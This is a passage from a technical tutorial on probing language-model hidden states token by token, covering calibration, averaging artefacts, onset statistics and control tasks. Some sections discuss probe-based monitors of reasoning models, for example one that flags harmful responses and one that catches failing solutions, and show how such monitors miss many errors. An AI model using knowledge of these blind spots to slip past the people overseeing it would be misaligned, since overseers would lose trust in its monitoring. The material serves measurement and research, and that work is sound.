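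Zur and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict $o_t$ from Llama's hidden state at each token, for ten mathematics problems. The average KL divergence was 0.11 in the best region of the network, where 0 is a perfect match. Always predicting the majority answer gave 0.85, and a uniform guess gave 1.53. A probe trained on a different model's hidden states for the same text, from a two-billion-parameter Gemma, scored 0.19. They interpret the gap between the two probes as evidence that Llama's states carry information about its later output beyond what is in the text. But the smaller model may just represent the text less well. They also held out token positions instead of whole problems, so the training set probably included tokens close to the test tokens. That would make both probes look better relative to the simple baselines, but it matters less for the comparison between the two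 models.

The estimated ceiling is noisy: for an answer with a true probability of 0.5, the standard error is 0.11 with 20 continuations and 0.035 with 200. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, confirmed that the error falls as one over the square root of the number of continuations. With 1,000 continuations per token, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp jumps, so most of the jitter in curves built from fewer continuations is sampling noise. At 30 continuations per token, smoothing between the jumps improved the estimates about as much as drawing 3.3 times as many samples, but it slightly worsened them around the largest jumps. Resampling only every 16 tokens tended to miss the jumps.

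Small samples also bias the ceiling upwards. Entropy estimated from $S$ continuations with $K$ possible answers is too low by about $(K-1)/(2S)$ nats on average. With five answers and 20 continuations, the bias is 0.1 nats, so a perfect probe would appear to fall short of the ceiling by that much. With 200 continuations, the bias is 0.01 nats.

The continuations must be sampled the same way as the runs being probed. Bigelow and colleagues generated each original text by always choosing the most probable token, but sampled the continuations at random, so their curves describe what a randomly sampled continuation would do from each point. The true $o_t$ is a martingale along randomly sampled text, but it can drift steadily towards one answer along a text of most probable tokens. If the model always picks the most probable token, the prompt already fixes the answer, so the information ceiling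 is at its maximum throughout and doesn't usefully limit the probe.

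## How to read a confidence curve

The ideal observer's confidence rises as fast as the evidence allows. The shape of a real curve also depends on how the experimenter fitted the probes, averaged the sequences and defined an onset. Each of these choices can produce a rise or dip that doesn't correspond to anything in the network.

### Whose confidence it is

The confidence at step $t$ is the probe's estimate of $Z$ given $h_t$. It is not a measurement of how certain the network is. After the sequence b a b a a b a a in the running example, the ideal posterior for A is 0.993. The network's own output is a prediction of the next symbol, and the best probability it can give to another a is

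$$0.8\times0.993+0.2\times0.007\approx0.796$$

Even a network that encodes A with certainty should output only 0.8 here, because the symbols are noisy. A probe confidence of 0.993 is therefore consistent with an output of 0.796.

The probe's confidence can also be much lower than the information in the hidden state justifies, if the state encodes $Z$ in a form that the probe can't use.

For an outcome latent, a probe's forecast can differ from the model's actual chance of success. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best probe trained on final outcomes outputs the average success rate among all runs with the same hidden states. This average equals the chance of success from the current text only if the hidden states keep everything in the text that bears on the outcome. Suppose two equally common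 texts lead to the same hidden state, and the model succeeds 90 per cent of the time from one and 30 per cent from the other. The best probe outputs the average, 60 per cent, for both texts.

### Three parts of the log loss

A probe's log loss mixes how much it can read with how well it states its probabilities. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use a standard decomposition that separates the two. Let $p_t$ be the probability of A that the probe outputs, and let $c_t$ be the true frequency of A among sequences that get this output. Then

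$$L_t=H(Z)-I(Z;p_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c_t\,\|\,p_t)\big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the base rates, which is the prior level of the log loss. The second is the information about $Z$ in the probe's output. The third is the calibration error, which is zero when the probe's probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, A should occur in 90 per cent of the sequences where the probe gives it a probability of 0.9.

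A probe that always outputs the prior has a calibration error of zero, because A occurs in 70 per cent of sequences. It is still useless, since it gives the same confidence for every sequence. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) makes the same point about medical predictions.

The table compares this probe with three others at step 4 of the running example. One outputs the ideal posterior, another doubles the ideal log-odds, and the third triples them.

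| Step-4 probe | Accuracy | Mean top-class confidence | Information (nats) | Calibration error (nats) | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.611 |
| Ideal posterior | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.447 |
| Log-odds doubled | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.164 | 0.090 | 0.537 |
| Log-odds tripled | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.164 | 0.251 | 0.698 |

The last three probes make the same predictions and have the same AUROC, also 0.80. But their average confidence ranges from 0.80 to 0.94, and the most overconfident probe has a worse log loss than the one that reads nothing. So a log loss above the prior level is not evidence that $Z$ is undecodable.

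A probe's output may also omit information that is in the hidden state. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) divides the loss of any predictor into miscalibration, information lost between the input and the score, and uncertainty that the input can't resolve. For a probe, the lost information is $I(Z;h_t)-I(Z;p_t)$, and the unresolvable uncertainty is $H(Z\mid h_t)$. Adjusting the probe's outputs afterwards can remove only the miscalibration.

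### Overfitting and heavy regularisation

An overfitted probe makes confident predictions from noise. Suppose A and B are equally common and the probe's inputs carry no information about which is correct. If the probe has fitted chance patterns in its training set, so that its log-odds on new sequences vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2, its held-out accuracy stays at 0.50 but its mean top-class confidence is about 0.78. This gap is the usual sign of overfitting. With the running example's 70/30 base rates and the same amount of noise, mean confidence is 0.79 and accuracy is 0.57, below the 0.70 from always guessing the more common class.

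Heavy regularisation instead shrinks the weights, which moves the outputs towards the base rate. At step 4, a strongly regularised probe might output 0.80 after an a and 0.54 after a b, where the ideal values are 0.903 and 0.368. Both outputs are above 0.5, so the probe always predicts A. Its accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.70, the same as with no input. Yet its AUROC is 0.80 and its log loss is 0.493, well below the prior level of 0.611. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would miss the first informative symbol.

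### Calibrating every step

Per-timestep probes are separate models, so their overconfidence or underconfidence can differ. If the step-4 probe outputs log-odds twice as large as they should be and the step-5 probe is well calibrated, mean confidence can fall from 0.90 to 0.86 entirely because of how the probes were fitted, even as accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86.

The most common repair is temperature scaling, which multiplies all of a probe's log-odds by one positive number $\beta$. The experimenter picks the $\beta$ that minimises log loss on a calibration set, which should be separate from both the training and the test sequences. Because $\beta$ is positive, scaling never changes which of two classes the probe rates as more likely. For the probe with tripled log-odds, the best $\beta$ is one third, and the log loss drops from 0.698 to 0.447. Berta and colleagues use this drop as an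 estimate of the calibration error, but it leaves out any miscalibration that a single multiplier can't fix.

One such case matters for the early steps. When a probe has fitted only noise, the best $\beta$ is close to zero, and the outputs move towards 0.5 instead of the base rate of 0.70. A version with a constant,

$$p'_t=\sigma(\beta_t s_t+\gamma_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the probe's original log-odds, can return to 0.70. This is Platt scaling, which King and colleagues used to turn the raw scores of their MEG classifiers into probabilities. Each step needs its own $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$.

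It helps to choose the penalty with recalibration in mind. For regularised logistic regression, Berta and colleagues show mathematically that the penalty with the lowest calibration error generally differs from the one that best separates the classes. They recommend selecting the model by its loss after recalibration, which excludes calibration errors that are easy to fix, and then recalibrating it.

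A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of A against the probe's output. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) explains that a long horizontal stretch means the outputs vary while the true frequency stays the same. The probe stuck at the prior always outputs 0.70, so it appears as a single point on the diagonal.

Many papers condense the diagram into one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. It is too high on small test sets. With 200 sequences spread over ten bins and confidences near 0.8, a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.07 from sampling error alone. Comparing log loss before and after recalibration avoids binning.

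Once the probes are calibrated, their mean top-class confidence at each step equals their accuracy, as it does for the ideal posterior in the table. The averaged confidence curve then adds nothing to the accuracy curve. Confidence is still useful because it has a value for each individual sequence.

### What averaging hides

Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and each sequence contains one decisive clue. The probe's confidence in the true class is 0.5 before the clue and 1.0 from the clue onwards. If the clue comes at step 4 in half the sequences and at step 8 in the other half, the mean confidence is 0.5 up to step 3, 0.75 from step 4 to step 7, and 1.0 at step 8. No sequence ever has a confidence of 0.75, although a plot of the mean looks as if confidence rises gradually. If the clue times are instead spread evenly over steps 4 to 8, the mean climbs in a straight line from 0.6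 to 1.0 over those steps, even though confidence in each sequence still jumps from 0.5 to 1.0 in a single step.

The simplest remedy is to plot a random sample of individual curves. A histogram of confidence at each step covers all the sequences. At step 5, the example's histogram would have one spike at 0.5 and another at 1.0, whereas with gradual accumulation, most sequences would fall in between.

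Individual confidence curves can be noisy on natural text. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to every token that reasoning models wrote, to predict harmful responses and mathematical errors. When the probe's input was a single token's hidden state, its output changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next and swung between extremes throughout the trace. An average over many such curves could still look smooth.

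Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that the representations change a great deal between tokens. The way the probes were trained may explain part of the swing. They took these probes from earlier work that trains on the last token, then read them at every position, and a probe can behave erratically on kinds of token absent from its training data.

They solved this by pooling the states of all tokens so far, which made the curves stable but also changed what a curve can show. In a running average over 1,000 tokens, the newest token has a weight of one thousandth, so even a sudden change in the state appears as a slow drift. They also tried a running maximum, which keeps the largest value that each feature has reached. It responds quickly to a new peak but doesn't show when a feature has gone back down.

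The third remedy is to align sequences to an event before averaging. In the two-clue example, counting steps from each sequence's own clue turns the staircase back into a single jump from 0.5 to 1.0. The event has to be defined independently of the probe's output. If a confidence curve is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each of 100 steps, its largest one-step rise is typically about 0.35. Aligning every sequence to its largest rise and then averaging would produce a clean jump of that size, even though the curves contain only noise.

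Measuring how confidence changes at an event requires a control for position, even when the event is identified without the probe. Subhnil and colleagues used repeated sampling to find the step in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's wrong solutions after which the model could hardly recover. Their probe's confidence in a correct answer was 0.035 lower at that step than at the other steps of the same solution. But such steps usually come late, and the difference shrank to 0.005 when they compared each one only with steps at a similar position, so most of the apparent drop was a difference between early and late steps.

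### Onset is a decision rule

Experimenters often reduce a curve to a single number, its onset. One common rule requires the score to exceed the prior level by three standard errors. For accuracy in the running example, the threshold is

$$0.70+3\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of test sequences. With $n=400$ it is about 0.77, and with $n=100$ it is about 0.84. The best possible accuracy is 0.80 at step 4 and 0.86 at step 5. An ideal probe with 400 test sequences therefore passes at step 4 in about 94 per cent of experiments. With 100 test sequences, it passes at step 4 only about one time in five, and step 5 becomes the most likely onset. The network and the probe are the same in both cases.

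The metric matters as much as the sample size. If each informative symbol matched $Z$ with probability 0.65 instead of 0.8, A would still be the more probable class after a single b, with probability 0.56. The best prediction at step 4 would therefore always be A, with an accuracy of 0.70, and a rule based on accuracy could not detect an onset there with any number of test sequences. The AUROC would be 0.65, so a rule based on AUROC could detect the first informative symbol.

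Long sequences add many chances for a false alarm. If an uninformative step crosses the threshold 1 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one crossing in 100 steps is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63$$

A limit of three standard errors has a false-crossing rate of about 0.13 per cent per step, which still adds up to about 13 per cent over 100 steps.

A sustained-crossing rule requires several crossings in a row and reports the first. If steps are independent and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false crossing, the chance of three in a row starting at a given step is one in a million. But errors at neighbouring steps are usually correlated. If they are almost identical, a false crossing at one step is likely to be followed by two more, so the rule prevents few false detections. It also misses information that is decodable only briefly.

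A permutation test takes the correlation into account. The experimenter

1. shuffles the labels among whole sequences, using the same shuffled labels at every step;
2. refits all the probes and records the highest score at any step;
3. repeats this, say, 1,000 times;
4. takes the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima as the threshold for the real curve.

If no step carries information about $Z$, there is only a 5 per cent chance that any step passes the maximum-based threshold. Unlike many alternatives, this threshold also keeps false alarms at uninformative steps within 5 per cent when $Z$ is decodable elsewhere in the sequence. If the experimenter also picks the best of several layers, each shuffle has to repeat that choice.

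A statistically significant score can still be tiny. King and colleagues use the $p$-value to indicate whether there is decodable information and the AUC to indicate how much. With enough test sequences, an accuracy of 0.71 is significant, so an onset should be reported with the size of the score.

### Why cluster tests do not date an onset

Brain researchers have argued about these rules for years, because their recordings have hundreds of time points. Many use a cluster-based permutation test, which finds runs of neighbouring time points that each pass a lenient threshold, adds up the statistics in each run, and compares these sums with the largest sum from each shuffle of the data. A long run of weak effects can then be significant even if no single point would be. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain revealed by magnetoencephalography*, for example, applied this test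 to its decoding curves.

Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019), in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data...*, point out that researchers read too much into the results of these tests. The $p$-value applies to the whole cluster, so it supports the claim that the conditions differ somewhere, but it does not control the error rate for the cluster's first point. Noise just before a real effect can pass the lenient threshold and join the cluster, which makes the estimated onset too early. If the effect starts weakly, its first points fail the threshold and the estimate is too late.

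Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, compared the size of these errors with those of other methods. He simulated 10,000 experiments, each with 50 trials of noise and 50 trials of noise plus a signal that began at 160 milliseconds and peaked at 250, and estimated the onset in each experiment.

| Method | Typical delay (ms) | Mean absolute error (ms) | Onset too early |
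|---|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | 24 | 24.8 | 5.6% |
| Cluster test | 34 | 34.0 | 0.3% |
| Cluster-depth test | 40 | 41.5 | 3.0% |
| Maximum statistic | 44 | 45.8 | 1.5% |
| False discovery rate | 22 | 48.6 | 32.3% |

Every method typically placed the onset too late because the signal was weak at first. The maximum statistic had the longest delay because it controls false alarms strictly. The cluster test placed the onset fairly accurately, although its $p$-value does not guarantee this. With 150 trials per condition, it was still 18 milliseconds late.

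The false discovery rate correction had the worst average error. It limits the share of false alarms among all significant points, so a large real effect late in the sequence also loosens the threshold for early points. This makes it a poor choice for dating the onset of decodability, because $Z$ may be decodable at most later steps.

Sassenhagen and Draschkow also ran a simulation. Rousselet reports that the cluster test put the onset too early in more than 20 per cent of their runs, compared with 0.3 per cent in the table. Their simulation used noise from a real recording and many electrodes, while Rousselet's used artificial noise for one electrode. The error rates evidently depend on the details of the data, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for hidden states. An experimenter can run the same kind of simulation, with a known onset, on data that resemble the network's.

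Rousselet has a more basic objection to all the threshold methods. An onset is a change from absence to presence, but testing each step separately doesn't test for a change between steps. With 100 test sequences in the running example, an accuracy of 0.80 at step 4 fails the three-standard-error rule and an accuracy of 0.86 at step 5 passes it. But the difference is only six percentage points, with a standard error of about four, so the data do not show that anything changed at step 5.

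Change-point detection looks for changes directly, by finding where to split the curve so that segments with different means and variances fit it best. It had the lowest average error in the simulation, but Rousselet set it to find two change points, which assumes that there is an effect.

A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty of an onset, whichever rule defines the onset. The experimenter draws sequences at random with replacement, repeats the analysis, and collects the resulting onsets. Rousselet resamples participants first, then trials within each participant. For networks, the experimenter would similarly resample networks trained from different random starting points, then sequences. If the experimenter refits the probes each time, all copies of a sequence have to stay on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise, probes are tested on sequences whose labels they saw in training.

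Comparing two onsets is safer than interpreting one because a delay common to both cancels out, but only if the two variables are about equally easy to decode. If both enter the hidden state gradually from step 4 but one has a stronger signal, that one crosses the threshold first.

### Better probabilities without better ranking

A monitor that stops a reasoning model's run when confidence falls below 20 per cent needs calibration, because it relies on the probabilities being accurate. Discrimination is enough if the monitor only sends the tenth of runs with the lowest confidence to a human reviewer, since the runs then only have to be in the right order.

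Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, measured both. Their tracker estimates, at each point of a solution, the chance that the final answer will be correct. "Prefix-safe" means that it uses nothing from later in the text. It assumes that the solution is in either a reliable state $H$ or an unreliable state $L$ and updates the odds with each new observation $o_t$:

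$$\log\frac{\pi_t(H)}{\pi_t(L)}=\log\frac{\mu_t(H)}{\mu_t(L)}+\log\frac{\ell_H(o_t)}{\ell_L(o_t)}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the belief just before the observation, allowing for a change of state since the previous observation, and $\pi_t$ is the belief after it. The probabilities of the observation in the two states are $\ell_H$ and $\ell_L$, which Song and colleagues estimated from other questions. An observation can be a single score such as the model's uncertainty about its next word, a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check", or the cluster that the model's hidden state belongs to.

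The table gives results on three sets of mathematics problems. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement, and so is a positive change in AUROC.

| Problems (model size) | Brier change, score only | AUROC change, score only | AUROC change, best richer signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, level 5 (7 billion) | −0.156 | +0.017 | +0.110 |
| RIMO-N (14 billion) | −0.163 | −0.043 | +0.054 |
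| AIME 2025 (14 billion) | −0.182 | −0.107 | −0.004 |

On the AIME problems, the tracker improved the Brier score by 0.182 over a moving average of the raw score, but it ranked the solutions considerably worse, as measured by AUROC, than the best of several simple methods. The comparison is a little uneven because only the AUROC baseline was the strongest of several. The tracker's Brier advantage was less consistent against a calibrated version of the last score.

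Song and colleagues also prove that this separation is possible in principle. Any strictly increasing adjustment of the outputs leaves AUROC unchanged but can raise or lower the Brier score. With per-timestep probes, an experimenter can apply a different adjustment of this kind at each step and turn a rise in the average confidence curve into a fall, without changing the AUROC at any step.

On the hardest MATH-500 problems, a tracker that combined the score with other signals had an AUROC of 0.500 after 5 per cent of the solution, 0.586 after 25 per cent, 0.733 after 75 per cent and 0.786 at the end. The raw score alone had an AUROC of 0.503 at the end. The tracker therefore became better at separating the two classes as the solution progressed, which a confidence curve could not have established.

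Song and colleagues also checked the tracker's beliefs against new attempts, sampling four continuations of each of 120 partial solutions per dataset. On one RIMO-N set, the beliefs had a Brier score of 0.247, better than that of the raw score, but their correlation with the actual success rates was −0.11. The mean success rate was 33 per cent, and a constant forecast of 33 per cent would have had a better Brier score, 0.222 or lower.

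One likely source of error is that the update treats successive observations as independent evidence, although they overlap because each comes from the whole text so far. In the running example, counting the first a twice would raise the belief in A from 0.903 to 0.974. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false for their data.

### Confidence that cannot locate the error

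If a probe can forecast a wrong answer, a drop in its confidence might mark the step where the reasoning failed. Subhnil and colleagues tested this on two Qwen3 reasoning models with four and eight billion parameters. Each model wrote 144,000 solutions to 35,854 hard mathematics problems.

To find where wrong solutions failed, they sampled 8 or 16 new continuations from many points in each one and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. They sorted the wrong solutions into three types. In a capability gap, the success rate was never above 10 per cent. In a near miss, it was still above 10 per cent at the last point they checked. The rest were lost midway, meaning the success rate was above 10 per cent at some point, then fell to 10 per cent or lower and stayed there.

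Their confidence probe is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of all steps so far. They trained it to predict final correctness and tested it on new problems. It had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used only text features, such as the frequency of backtracking sentences. It was also well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger.

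Yet the probe still gave at least a 50 per cent chance of a correct answer at the end of many of the larger model's wrong solutions: 81 per cent of those lost midway, 80 per cent of the capability gaps and 47 per cent of the near misses. A well-calibrated probe can miss this many errors because calibration is measured over all solutions, and only about 17 per cent of the larger model's were wrong. A probe that always output the base rate of 83 per cent would be perfectly calibrated and miss every error. Raising the cutoff from 50 per cent towards the base rate would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

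The confidence probe usually scored solutions lost midway higher than near misses, with an AUROC of 0.76 for that ordering. A second probe, trained on the same hidden states to predict the success rates of the continuations, tended to score near misses higher, with an AUROC of 0.40 for the same ordering. The two probes also differed in their attention pattern and training schedule, so the labels may not be the only reason for the reversal. But because the order depends on the probe, the confidence probe's ranking can't be read as the model's own ranking of which failures are worse.

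Subhnil and colleagues' probes were no better than a simple rule at locating the failing step. This step typically comes 70 to 75 per cent of the way through a solution, so the rule, which served as a baseline, predicted a fixed fraction of the solution's length. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the failing step. In the smaller model's solutions, choosing the step with the largest drop in a probe's output was correct 30 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the rule. A probe trained specifically to find the failing step was correct 46.3 per cent of the time on a larger test set, where the rule was correct 46.9 per cent of the time. This probe scored below the rule in all ten training runs.

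Some evidence suggests that the hidden states hold more information than the length does. Averaging five of the specialised probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to 5.0. The labels also limit how well any probe could score. When the true success rate is near 10 per cent, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the step at which the estimate falls below the 10 per cent limit is uncertain. Because of a storage error, the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step in about half of the solutions.

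A live monitor may also be unable to tell whether a step is the point of no return, because that depends on the success rates at all later steps, which the text so far may not determine. When the model can still either recover or go further wrong, even an ideal observer can't identify the point of no return as it happens.

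## Probe capacity, control tasks and untrained networks

A flexible probe can compute $Z$ itself from a hidden state that only stores the inputs, so a high held-out score doesn't show how much of the computation the network did. Experimenters check for this by also training probes on random labels, on the hidden states of untrained networks, and on the raw inputs.

### Fitting any labels at all

A linear probe on $d$ activations has $d$ weights and one constant. To make it output $+1$ for every A sequence and $-1$ for every B sequence in a training set of $N$, the weights must satisfy $N$ equations:

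$$w_t\cdot h_t^{(i)}+b_t=\pm1,\qquad i=1,\dots,N$$

If $N\le d+1$, there are at least as many unknowns as equations. As long as the equations are independent, a solution exists for every choice of signs, so the probe can fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. The equations are nearly always independent when the activations are real-valued and differ between sequences.

Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 covers larger samples. For states in general position, the share of all $2^N$ possible labellings that a linear probe can fit perfectly is

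$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

With 256 activations, the share is 1 up to 257 sequences, exactly one half at 514, and about 0.02 per cent at 600. With the 2,560 activations of a small language model, it stays at 1 up to 2,561 sequences. A probe fitted to such a model's states on 1,000 sequences would reach perfect training accuracy at every step, including steps before any evidence about $Z$ had arrived.

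The running example is an exception at its early steps. After three symbols, each of the eight possible states occurs with both labels, so no probe can separate the classes, even on the training data.

Testing a probe on held-out sequences can show that it has only fitted its training set, but not that it has learned a rule of its own, because such a rule also works on new sequences.

### Control tasks and selectivity

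Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem for parts of speech. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise a word from its hidden state can memorise the word's tag during training. Because held-out sentences contain mostly the same words, the probe can tag those correctly too, even if the network has no representation of nouns and verbs.

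Their control task gives each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, with the same tag frequencies as in real text. Every occurrence of the word then gets that tag, whatever the sentence. Because the tags are random, the network had no reason to encode them. Because they are consistent, a probe can still learn them, one word at a time. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

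$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
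| Same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random tags, so its small advantage on the real tags could easily come from memorising words. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it didn't help here. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units helped a lot and barely reduced accuracy.

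A less selective probe can sometimes be the better choice. When predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the task and 93.0 on the control, while a simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0 and 82.4. Hewitt and Liang accept that the simpler probe may miss some information about sentence structure, and that an experimenter might then prefer the more flexible one, with its size or weights restricted.

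Control tasks can also change a comparison between two sets of hidden states. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second. On random tags, the scores were 71.2 and 65.2. Words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the higher part-of-speech score there may come partly from memorising each word's tag, rather than from a better representation of parts of speech. The same could happen when comparing two time steps.

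### Random labels for sequences

The simplest way to apply this idea to per-timestep probes is to shuffle the labels among whole sequences. This is a useful test for information leaking from the training set to the test set, but it doesn't measure capacity. A new sequence's random label is unrelated to anything in the training set, so without leakage a probe of any size should score at the prior level.

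As in the permutation test, every step of a sequence has to get the same shuffled label. If each state had its own random label, neighbouring states from the same sequence would no longer share one, and the test would miss the leak that comes from pooling the states and splitting them by step.

For continuous variables, a shuffled control also gives a prior level in the variable's own units. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, probed agents that learn to predict simple physical systems, such as a pole balanced on a cart. They held out whole episodes and reported each probe's error as a percentage of the error with shuffled targets, which made errors in metres and in radians per second comparable. The errors were mostly 0 to 7 per cent for positions and 3 to 22 per cent for velocities, so velocity was harder to read.

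Random labels measure a probe's capacity only if they depend on something that recurs in held-out sequences, as words do. This could be the first token, the current token or the position in the sequence. In the running example, it could be the opening, meaning the first three symbols. The experimenter gives each of the eight possible openings, from aaa to bbb, a random label and uses it for every sequence with that opening.

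How hard this is for a linear probe depends on how the state encodes the symbols. If the state at step 3 holds the three symbols as three separate numbers and nothing else, a linear probe can fit only 104 of the 256 possible labellings of the openings, while a probe with a modest hidden layer can fit all 256. But if the network mixes the symbols into seven or more activations so that the eight states are in general position, Cover's formula shows that a linear probe can fit all 256 too.

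The control score can change over the sequence for reasons unrelated to the probe. Suppose six of the eight openings get the label A, so the control task's prior level is 0.75. At step 3, the probe can read the opening perfectly and scores 1.00 on the control task, but it scores only 0.70 on the real task because no evidence about $Z$ has arrived. By step 8, the network has built up the best possible evidence about $Z$ and lost the opening, which never helped predict the next symbol. The probe now scores 0.75 on the control task and 0.94 on the real one. Selectivity has risen from −0.30 to 0.19, and about half of that rise comes from the fall in the control score. Plotting the two scores separately shows how much each contributes to the change.

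The maximum score is also higher on the control task. It is 1.00 there because the label is a fixed function of the inputs, but only 0.94 on the real task because the symbols are noisy. Negative selectivity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the probe is computing the variable itself rather than reading it from the network's hidden state.

### Controls for position

A per-timestep probe with absolute step numbers covers only one position, so position can't help it. A probe that pools many positions can use position, as Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) recognised in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They ran LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks, once with written reasoning and once with an immediate answer. They copied the hidden state of each reasoning token into the second run, just before the answer, and recorded whether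 the answer was then correct. On average, it was correct for 17 per cent of LLaMA's states and 28 per cent of Qwen's.

They then trained a linear probe for each task to predict from a single hidden state whether copying it would work. Each probe used states from all positions, and all states from the same question stayed in one fold. The average AUROC was 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen. But copying worked more often for states from early positions, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was.

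To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on two kinds of altered labels. The "origin" control gives all states at one position the same random label, for instance "works" for every state at token 17, so a probe can predict the labels only by recovering the position. The "within-position" control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. This preserves each position's true success rate but removes any other relation between a state and its label. They measure selectivity as a difference in AUROC instead of accuracy.

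| Average over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The within-position control is more relevant because it shows how much a probe gains from the actual relation between position and success. That gain is small. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 50 probes. The weakest probe, Qwen's for a task about judging causes, had an AUROC of 0.524, which was 0.042 above its within-position control but 0.021 below its origin control.

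Position therefore can't explain most of the result, but question difficulty still might, because the within-position shuffle also breaks the link between a label and its question. If copying works at many positions for easy questions and at few for hard ones, a probe that detects only difficulty would beat this control. Comparing states within the same question, as in the tests of pooled AUROC described earlier, would show whether the probe detects more than difficulty.

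### What a control score measures

A control task is meant to measure the probe. If it measured only the probe, its score would be the same for any hidden states. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the part-of-speech control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. They used a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers, and a method with no external classifier, which trains a prefix (a set of vectors placed before the text) so that the model itself outputs the tag.

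| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Reset copy, real tags | Reset copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

All three methods did worse on random tags after the reset. The control score therefore depends on the hidden states too, probably because words are easier to recognise from the hidden states of a trained network.

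The two checks give different answers about which method is safest. The trained prefix has the lowest selectivity of the three on GPT-2, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the reset copy's real tags it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.6 per cent, so it seems to learn the least on its own. Li and colleagues trust the second check. But the prefix has to work through the network's own layers, and random layers may block it, so its failure on the reset copy doesn't prove that it adds nothing when the layers are trained.

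Despite the objection, an experimenter can reasonably use selectivity to compare two probes on the same states. But a difference in selectivity between two steps, layers or networks may come from the states, so it doesn't show that the probe contributed more in one case than in the other.

### The case for the strongest probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue for using the best-performing probe, whereas many researchers prefer simple probes because they seem less able to learn the task themselves. If the aim is to measure the mutual information between $Z$ and the hidden state, every probe's gain over the base rates is a lower bound, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest one. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the state holds the information or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can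 only succeed if the information is there.

They also object to penalising memorisation, because memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. The best possible solver for the part-of-speech control is a lookup table with no learned parameters, so choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at lookup.

Instead of random labels, Pimentel and colleagues propose a control function $c$, which strips the hidden state down to something simpler, such as the identity of the current word. The gain is the extra information in the full state:

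$$\mathcal G=I(Z;h_t)-I\big(Z;c(h_t)\big)=I\big(Z;h_t\mid c(h_t)\big)$$

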